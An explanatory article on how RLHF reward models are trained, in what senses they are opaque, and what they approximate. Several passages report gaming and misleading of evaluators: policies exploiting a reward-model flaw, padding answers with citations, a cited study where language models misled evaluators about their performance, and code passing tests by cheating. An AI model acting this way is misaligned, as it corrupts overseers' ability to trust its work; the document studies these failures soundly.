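# Opaque Reward Models in RLHF and the Policies They Train

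## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, and the developers of other leading chatbots also adopted it. RLHF involves two neural networks, a reward model and a policy. The reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The policy is the language model that will answer users, and training adjusts it until its answers score well on the reward model. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic governed by its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training rather than written by people. Nobody can read these weights the way one reads a written rule, so nobody can fully read either the reward model or the policy it is used to train.

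Understanding how a reward model is trained and used makes it easier to assess the common claim that an opaque reward model makes the policy even more opaque, because the standard that shaped the policy is itself obscure. The claim is plausible and may be partly true, but it depends on assumptions about what a reward model is and how it acts on the policy.

### From comparisons to a score

The process starts from a base model, a language model that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama base model from Meta. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders,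 internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. So developers first fine-tune the base model on example answers. For the InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and the later steps, and fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next, the developers sample several answers to the same prompt, and annotators pick the ones they prefer. These comparisons serve as training data. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed crowdworkers two candidate replies at each step of a conversation. Ouyang's annotators instead ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning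 Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute scores early on but found that people had trouble giving fine-grained ones consistently.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. That network condenses the text so far into a list of 1,280 numbers, and its ordinary last layer turns the list into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. To make a reward model, they replaced that layer with one that multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. This produces one number for the whole prompt and answer, with no explanation. The new layer starts from random values, while the layers beneath it keep what the language model had already learned. The final sum is easy to follow, but the 1,280 numbers that go into it are hard to interpret.

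Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model the same way, from GPT-3. They kept it to 6 billion weights even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

Training needs some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. If the reward model gives two answers to one prompt the scores r1 and r2, then

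P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' points to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.7. The gap is 0.5 and sigmoid(0.5) is 0.62, so the reward model predicts that an annotator will pick the first answer 62 times in 100. The training loss for a comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

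loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.47 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0.97 if the annotator preferred the second, to which the model had assigned a 38% probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.2 and 10.7, but the gap is still 0.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their annotators' own example answers averaged zero. Since each comparison is between answers to a single prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of tax advice does not show that the poem was the better answer.

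The Bradley-Terry model makes a rough assumption about people. It implies that annotators hardly ever err when the gap in quality is large, so the researchers who first used the formula in this setting allowed for a 10% chance that the human answers at random. More broadly, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reality departs in several ways from the standard formalism, in which one human has desires that fit some reward function.

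### What the policy maximises

Developers train a reward model so that they don't need an annotator for every answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such episodes to train a policy. For their simpler tasks, continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough, or one for every 400 scored answers. Most of the policy's feedback was therefore the reward model's extrapolation from those comparisons.

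The score alone makes a poor target. Ziegler and colleagues expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text even on a task as simple as continuing a passage in a positive tone. The objective therefore has a second term:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus beta × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer sampled from the policy. The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to give an answer than the reference policy is, averaged over the policy's own answers. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Some papers write the formula with the inverse of beta, in which case a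 larger number allows more movement. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where there is some reason to expect the reward model to be accurate. It also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize the score could end up giving just a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who take it over from earlier work, give it as

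policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The best policy, in other words, takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Take the two answers from before, with scores of 1.2 and 0.7, and let the reference policy make them equally likely. With a beta of 0.5, the best policy makes the first about 2.7 times as likely as the second. With a beta of 0.1 it makes it about 148 times as likely, on the same half-point gap. An answer to which the reference policy gives no probability at all stays at zero, however high its score.

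Actual training only approaches this optimum. Nor can anyone read the best policy straight off the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The formula turns out to be more useful backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = beta × log[policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + beta × log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, a score recovered from how much more likely one model makes an answer than another model does. The second term depends only on the prompt, so the implicit reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, as the Bradley-Terry scores were. This does no harm, since rewards that differ only by such a constant lead to the same predicted preferences and the same best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues show. In the example, a policy that makes the first answer 2.7 times as likely as the second, at a beta of 0.5, implies a reward gap of 0.5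 × log 2.7, or about 0.5, which matches the gap in the original scores.

One can compute an implicit reward for any two models that assign probabilities to answers, even if no reward model was used to train one from the other. If a policy falls short of the optimum, the formula gives the reward for which that policy would have been optimal, which may not match the reward model's actual scores.

### Where the method came from

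The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), in which people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from comparisons, but in some of the closest earlier work the tasks were small enough to treat the reward as a weighted sum of hand-coded features, which a person can read. Christiano and colleagues worked with robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom and with games for which they coded no features. For these tasks, which were too complex for hand-made features, they used deep neural networks for both the reward and the policy, and a person could no longer read the reward.

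Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later. Their annotators chose the best of four texts, so the loss used a many-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which divides the exponential of the winner's score by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Ouyang and colleagues then turned the procedure into the three-step recipe that others copied, which trains the model on example answers, then trains a reward model, then applies reinforcement learning. Their annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

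Bai and colleagues departed from the simple three-step process by retraining both the reward model and the policy roughly every week on fresh comparisons, many of them between answers from the latest policies. In such a setup, a series of reward models shapes the finished policy.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, meaning everything that happens to a language model after its initial training on text. There are now several alternatives to RLHF, which differ in how much of the original procedure they keep.

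Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It replaces r1 and r2 in the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit rewards of the two answers. Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt, so the policy can be trained with ordinary gradient steps on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the method's main advantages. DPO leaves no separate reward network to be opaque, but the policy's own weights still encode a reward.

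With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons that annotators would otherwise make, often by following a rubric, a set of written criteria. A developer can still train a reward model on these comparisons. With automatically checkable rewards, a program tests whether a sum is right or code runs, so no preferences are needed. These rewards suit mathematics and programming, but they are little help in judging whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

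*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still builds its chapter on RLHF around the older pipeline of Bradley-Terry reward models and a KL penalty, and presents AI feedback and DPO as later departures. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still has an advantage over simpler methods such as DPO, although he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify. Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several sampled answers for further fine-tuning.

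Published recipes combine training methods. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert worked on, was trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. DeepSeek R1, which made such rewards famous, learned its reasoning mostly from problems with checkable answers, but its last stage also used reward models for general preferences. Newer recipes, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, train several specialist models and then distil them into one. If a reward model shaped one of the specialists, it can indirectly influence the final model.

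Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. ChatGPT and Claude are publicly known to have been trained with RLHF, but outsiders cannot tell how much of their present behaviour comes from a separate reward network.

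## What it means to call a reward model opaque

People call a reward model opaque for four reasons. One is that its developer hasn't disclosed how it is used, as when OpenAI hasn't told outsiders how far a separate reward network shapes ChatGPT. Another is that the model is hard to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues had every weight of their own reward model and would still have struggled to say what its internal numbers stood for. A report from OpenAI could solve the first problem, but publishing more wouldn't solve the second. The other two reasons are that nobody has checked whether the scores track what people want and that nobody can say whose judgments they reflect. A reward model can have any of these problems without the others, so it matters which one a critic means.

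### Secrecy

A reward model can be opaque to outsiders through secrecy, when its developer withholds the model, the data or the method. In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies and states from two other reasons an algorithm may be opaque to someone. The person may lack the training to read code, or the algorithm may work at a scale too large for people to reason about.

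Developers can also disclose some parts and withhold others. If a developer publishes a reward model's weights but withholds the comparisons it was trained on, outsiders can compute the score of any answer but can't trace a strange score back to the annotators' choices that produced it.

### Mechanistic opacity

Mechanistic opacity means not knowing how a network computes its output, even with full access to its weights. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described an older version of this problem in computer simulations and called it epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) argued that simulation raises new questions for the philosophy of science, partly because of this opacity. According to a review of his earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, opacity arises when a computation runs too fast for people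 to follow in detail, or when no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs.

A reward model easily meets the first condition. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 190 years to check the computation for a single token in the 6-billion-weight reward model that Ouyang and colleagues used.

The second condition is less clear, because the weights and the arithmetic are an explicit algorithm of a sort. AI3SD's recorded talk *Interpreting opacity* starts from the puzzle that leading designers call their neural networks uninterpretable, even though we know everything that goes on inside a network and usually what data it learned from. We seem to lack a description at the level at which people give reasons, such as "these numbers register whether the answer apologises, and an apology lowers the score".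 Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require such explanations to identify causes inside the model and to be falsifiable, so a plausible story is not enough. Even this kind of opacity may have more than one source. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of network opacity and traces each to a single property of the network.

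Whether a process is opaque also depends on who is examining it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines the problem as a responsible person being unable to survey, in time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* adds that opacity depends on what that person considers relevant. A developer with training records may be able to see that a reward model's scores for medical answers shifted after a new group of annotators joined. An auditor who has only the same model's finished weights can't see this.

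Whether a reward model is opaque also depends on the question being asked. Anyone with the weights can predict a score perfectly by running the model, but doing so brings them no closer to explaining it. Someone without the weights might notice that answers ending in an offer of further help nearly always score higher, and could then predict many scores fairly well without knowing what happens inside the model. Which of these abilities is enough depends partly on what is at stake. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the opacity problem is entangled with values other than the pursuit of knowledge.

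### Link uncertainty

A model can be fully readable and still be a poor guide to what it represents. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty".

Her first example is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, so he placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. This repeats until no coin moves, and the board ends up segregated. But when Schelling introduced the model, nobody had evidence that such preferences drove real people's moves, so the model showed only how segregation could arise. Researchers tested the link many years later and found limited support for it.

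A reward model's target can mean either the annotators' choices or the quality of an answer for the person who asked. The training loss rewards accurate predictions of the choices, and a developer can test those predictions on comparisons left out of training. The developer usually also wants the score to rise with the answer's quality, but more comparisons from the same annotators can't show whether it does, since the annotators may themselves choose badly. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which both people and preference models (another name for reward models) favoured answers that echoed the user's views over correct ones. Such a reward model predicts annotators' choices well but is a poor guide to which answers are correct. Experiments are needed to measure how well a reward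 model does at either task in practice.

### Ethical opacity

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argue that RLHF, as companies use it, produces "ethical opacity", meaning that it is unclear whose judgments shaped the model and what instructions those people were given. They give three reasons.

A reward model can be opaque because the criteria given to annotators are vague. Many developers ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, criteria that Anthropic researchers chose in 2021 partly because they were simple and memorable. When Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". Two annotators can both follow such instructions even if one thinks it harmful to discuss drug doses and the other thinks it harmful to withhold them.

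The public also doesn't normally learn who the annotators were. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that annotators may be underpaid and tempted to have a language model do the task, in which case its output is treated as human preference. Annotators also have an incentive to give the ratings they expect their mostly Western employers to want. Knowing their nationalities would therefore not be enough to determine whose values the data contain.

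The last reason is that companies keep changing their systems without announcing it, so by the time a researcher has worked out what RLHF did to one version, users may have another.

Of these complaints, unannounced changes and undisclosed annotators are largely matters of secrecy, and a company could fix both by publishing more. Vague criteria are harder to fix. Bai and colleagues said openly that they had left the words undefined, but readers still can't tell what each crowdworker took "harmful" to mean, and neither can the developer unless it asked. This part of ethical opacity would remain even after full disclosure, which is the best reason for treating ethical opacity as a separate category.

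### Four ways of scoring an answer

Comparing a reward model with other ways of scoring answers shows that a scoring method can have one of these kinds of opacity without another. The alternatives include a secret formula that adds up three named features of an answer, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) with a published rubric, and a panel of human graders who can't explain their choices.

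| Scoring method | Secrecy | Mechanistic opacity | Link uncertainty | Ethical opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with public weights and data | None for the published parts | High | Depends on testing, which anyone can do | High, unless the developer documents annotators and instructions |
| Secret formula with three named features | High for outsiders | None for the developer | High until someone tests it | High for outsiders |
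| LLM judge with a published rubric | None for the rubric, possibly high for the judge | High | Depends on testing both the judge and the rubric | Low for the criteria, possibly high for the judge's own training |
| Panel of graders who can't explain their choices | None, if the panel and its instructions are public | High | Low for the panel's own preferences, open for anything else | Low for who judged and under which instructions, high for how they read them |

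Publishing the reward model's data reduces ethical opacity less than one might expect, because a typical record contains only a prompt, two answers and a label showing which was preferred. It omits who made the choice, what instructions they had and whether they hesitated.

Suppose the secret formula gives half a point for each source cited and one point for replying in the user's language, and subtracts a hundredth of a point for each word. Its developer can explain every score. An outsider who knew the three features, and that the formula simply added them, could work out the weights from four well-chosen answers and their scores, because there are at most four unknowns (three weights and perhaps a constant). Even so, the developer may have no evidence that people prefer answers with high scores. The formula is then in the same position as Schelling's checkerboard in its early years. The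 formula would stop being transparent if one of its features were "politeness" as measured by a neural network.

An LLM judge's rubric is only part of its input, and what the judge does with it is as hard to read as anything else a large network does. Many judges also write out their reasoning, which can help a good deal but isn't a reliable account of the computation. A commenter on Schliesser's post described testing a language model as a safety classifier on stories that implied an attraction between the characters but contained no explicit sex. The written reasoning showed that the model had registered the attraction but passed the stories because the instructions asked only about explicit sex. She could see how to fix the instructions, though she had learned little about the network.

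The human panel is opaque in much the same way as the network. Under the same post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that much of the opacity in relying on language models resembles the opacity in relying on human experts, and Schliesser agreed. One reader objected that we have far more background familiarity with people than with AI. Another argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy did something, while nobody can do the same with a language model. The second objection works for officials who keep files and remember their reasons, but not for graders who can't explain their choices. So mechanistic opacity alone can't make a reward model worse than the people it replaces. But replacing the panel with a network requires additional evidence that the network's scores correspond to the panel's choices.

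### Whether the mechanism matters

Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than a neural network's complexity, is the main obstacle to using the network to understand the world. She supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally hard to interpret.

One of them tells melanoma from healthy moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its training images showed mostly white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones.)

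Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of more than 700,000 hospital patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult to predict, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is only weak evidence of illness. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can suggest hypotheses about disease, but someone still has to test them.

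The third network used photographs from dating sites to guess sexual orientation. Given five photographs each of one gay man and one straight man, it labelled them correctly 91% of the time. Its developers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both orientation and facial features. But they acknowledged that the network picked up on grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. So it offers almost no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. The three networks are equally opaque but differ greatly in what people can learn from them, so Sullivan concludes that opacity doesn't explain the difference.

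Philosophers still disagree about this. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that others commonly echo Sullivan's view, but raises doubts about it. If the view is right, it would be attractive for developers of reward models, who could concentrate on checking scores against people's judgments without interpreting the weights.

But Sullivan accepts that how the network works inside does matter when the details change the overall result, or when the question is about the model itself. She also relies on some indirect inspection of the network. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, can show that a classifier meant to tell dogs from wolves is responding to snow in the background.

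Both exceptions apply to a reward model once a developer trains a policy on it. Training changes the policy's answers to raise the scores the reward model gives them, whereas a mole's appearance doesn't change in response to the melanoma classifier. Deep Patient would have the same problem if a hospital paid its clinics to lower their patients' predicted risk of disease. If the network treats a test as a sign of disease, the clinics could lower the predictions by ordering fewer tests, without making the patients any healthier.

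The formula for the best policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reward model judges answers well, except that it adds 2 points whenever an answer contains a certain stock phrase. The reference policy uses the phrase in one answer out of 10,000. A developer who tests the reward model on pairs of such answers will see the phrase in about one pair in 5,000, so the flaw will barely affect the measured accuracy. If the developer then trains a policy with a beta of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the probability of answers with the phrase by exp(2 / 0.2), or about 22,000, relative to answers that are otherwise equally good. The phrase then appears in about 69% of answers. With a beta of 0.5, it would appear in about 0.5%.

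One could defend Sullivan by calling this link uncertainty after all. The developer had evidence about the reference policy's answers but none about the answers that training would produce, and fresh comparisons of the new answers would expose the phrase. Bai and colleagues collected such comparisons when they retrained their models each week. The defence is fair, but these comparisons reveal the flaw only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and only if annotators notice what is wrong. Knowledge of the mechanism could reveal the flaw beforehand. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues more generally that safety requires functional understanding of AI systems, and recommends borrowing strategies from the life sciences to work out how their parts are organised.

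Under the three-feature formula, ten extra citations of ten words each would add 5 points to an answer and subtract 1 point for length. Anyone who has read the formula can therefore tell, before training starts, that the policy is likely to pad its answers with sources. The formula doesn't show whether users would mind, so the developer still has to ask them.

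## What a reward model approximates

People often describe a reward model as an approximation of human preferences. This could mean that it approximates the choices annotators recorded, the judgments they would reach after careful thought, what the developer intends, or what is good for the people who use the policy.

Annotators' quick choices, their considered choices, the developer's wishes and the user's interests can differ on a single question. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. One answer is warm and says yes, while the other is drier and warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Seven out of ten annotators, working quickly, pick the warm answer. With ten minutes and a reference book, eight of the ten would have picked the warning. The developer would prefer an answer that sends the user to a pharmacist.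 But it's Saturday night and the pharmacy is shut, so the warning in plain words would serve the user best.

Training fits only the recorded choices. Let p be the share of annotators who chose the warm answer, and d its score minus the score of the other one. The average loss on this pair is

−p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(d)),

which is smallest when sigmoid(d) equals p. With p at 0.7, the best gap is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the warm answer. If the annotators had recorded their considered judgments, p would be 0.2 and the gap would be about 1.39 in favour of the warning. The developer's intentions and the user's interests don't appear in the loss at all. They can affect the score only by changing the records, for instance if the developer writes better instructions or gives annotators more time.

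The recorded choices needn't all come from people, either. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes a series of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. People verified some of the annotations, and language models then did the rest of the curation under human guidance.

### What annotators are for

Whether a reward model is a good approximation depends on what the annotators were supposed to contribute. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers seldom make clear which one they have in mind.

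Under extension, annotators apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. A reward model is good if its scores match what the developer would have chosen, and the developer can overrule any annotator who gets it wrong. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' own, and they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a rough cut-off when choosing annotators.

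Under the evidence model, annotators help the developer find something out. If the question is whether a drug dose is correct, the developer needs annotators who know about drugs, and agreement among them suggests they are right. If the question is whether a phrase is offensive, Coyne thinks the developer should track the community's view. The developer then needs a representative sample, and should want the model to predict a 60% chance of objection when 60% of the community would object. Removing annotators who disagree with the majority would make the sample less representative.

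Under authority, annotators make decisions rather than report on anything, and their decisions bind the developer even if it disagrees. Coyne recommends this for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election. He doesn't think a lone crowdworker has this authority. The annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree in advance to accept their decisions. In this role, recorded choices come closest to being the right target, but representative datasets are scarce, partly because annotation is expensive.

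Low agreement between researchers and crowdworkers can therefore be good or bad, depending on what the crowdworkers were meant to do. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If the crowdworkers' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, they were doing it badly. Coyne reads the project as closer to the evidence model, because the researchers didn't select crowdworkers for agreement and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. On that reading, we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the crowdworkers noticed things the researchers had missed or were careless.

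Many projects mix the roles. OpenAI told its annotators to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views. Different annotators will apply different standards, and the reward model averages the results. Coyne proposes that developers split annotation into separate questions, each with a suitable role and its own annotators. Somebody must then decide how much each question counts towards the final score. Coyne replies that any single score already contains a hidden weighting. That's true, but it leaves open who should set the weights.

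### Judging what one cannot see

Annotators judge what they believe a system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study in which language models misled evaluators who were short of time or expertise into thinking the models had done better at question answering and programming than they had.

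Lang and Forré describe three obstacles to accurate feedback. Evaluators may see only part of what happened. They may see all of it and still be unable to judge it, as when a non-mathematician checks a proof. They may also know what they value but be unable to express it as a number. Asking for comparisons instead of scores helps only with this last problem, because a person who can't tell whether one proof is valid won't do much better comparing two.

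To fix this, they attribute the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. If the evaluator approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, not that hovering is. They represent a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. To model the feedback, they multiply each feature's believed strength by how much the evaluator values that feature, then add the results. With enough varied feedback, one can solve for the values.

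Sometimes the feedback isn't varied enough. If an evaluator always assumes that code which passes its tests is also correct, the two features vary together in the evaluator's beliefs. We can then infer only their combined value from the feedback, so the value of a program that passes the tests by cheating is uncertain. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all the observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur.

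A developer would need to know what evaluators believe, which is difficult in practice. In earlier work on partial observability, Lang, Scott Emmons and others modelled a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré now consider this unrealistic. They suggest using a large language model's internal representations as a stand-in for the features that people think in, but they haven't tested this. Ordinary RLHF doesn't correct for evaluators' beliefs and credits their approval to whatever the system actually did.

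### When annotators disagree

Even annotators who see everything and make no mistakes can want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they had in mind. Because the reward model must give each answer a single score, it has to combine the conflicting choices.

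A Bradley-Terry reward model provably combines annotators' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. It ranks each answer by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

As a result, the reward model can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. For example, 60% of annotators might rank three answers to a prompt A over B over C, while the other 40% rank them B over C over A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A in 40% and C in all of them, for an average of 0.7. C averages 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B first.

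Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these numbers gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. No set of three scores can reproduce all the choices, and the fitted model is wrong about every pair.

| Comparison | Share of annotators who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

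Reinforcement learning would then magnify the error. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely and beta is 0.1, the best policy makes B about 21 times as likely as A.

The result also depends on C, which hardly anybody wants. Without C, the model would be trained only on comparisons in which A beats B 60% of the time, and it would score A about 0.41 higher. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a third of the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would come first.

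Whether the reward model got the wrong answer depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B is then the better choice, with an average value of 0.94 against 0.6 for A. Now suppose the majority values B at just 0.1, and the minority values C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. Each group's ranking is unchanged, so the annotators would make the same choices, but A is now worth 0.92 on average and B only 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

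Their example of the harm is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but could cost poorer students a great deal. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help, though they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that disagreement is often harmless. When it is random noise that affects all answers alike, the reward model normally ranks the answers by their average value.

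Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect of hidden context by training reward models on comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. Annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them gets no label for which criterion was used. Siththaranjan's team tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of the jailbreaks, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52%, and one trained on both sets did so for 25%.

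They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The ranges were wider, relative to the differences between answers, when the two kinds of data were mixed, so the method can detect unrecorded disagreement. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range cut one such model's rate of harmful preferences from 32% to 13% without making it worse at judging helpfulness. This rule cautiously avoids answers that some of the data strongly disfavors, but it doesn't settle whose preferences should win.

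### What comparisons leave open

Even if annotators were accurate and unanimous, their choices wouldn't determine a single reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable given unlimited data of various kinds in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Much of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the arbitrary constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores.

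The size of the gaps between scores is more troublesome. If annotators err in just the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, their error rate reveals how close two answers are, whereas choices made without error reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones. The size of the gap matters a great deal with a KL penalty. At a beta of 0.5, widening the gap from 0.5 to 5 raises the factor favoring the better answer from 2.7 to about 22,000, though the order is the same.

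So the strength of a policy's training signal depends on an assumption about human error. When annotators split 60 to 40, the formula treats the answers as nearly equal in quality. The split might instead come from two groups with strong opposing preferences, or from a difference that 40% of annotators missed.

These theorems assume unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues leave smaller datasets to future work. Real datasets are finite, so they rule out fewer reward functions. If the more accurate answer also cites more sources in every recorded comparison, then a reward model that counts citations will predict the choices as well as one that checks facts. The two models will score an answer full of invented citations differently. No recorded comparison includes such an answer, but a policy might learn to write one. How the network scores it depends partly on what the network learned as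 a language model.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from some kinds of data in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever a new environment behaves differently. This applies to tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot that was trained in simulation and then used in the real world. The result relies on the reward depending on what happens after each action, so it doesn't directly apply to a reward model that scores one complete answer.

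### What accuracy scores measure

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score on held-out comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of the annotators who had labelled its training data about 72% of the time, and those of annotators who had not contributed to that data about 70% of the time. So it had learned something that generalised to new annotators, at least those hired and instructed in the same way.

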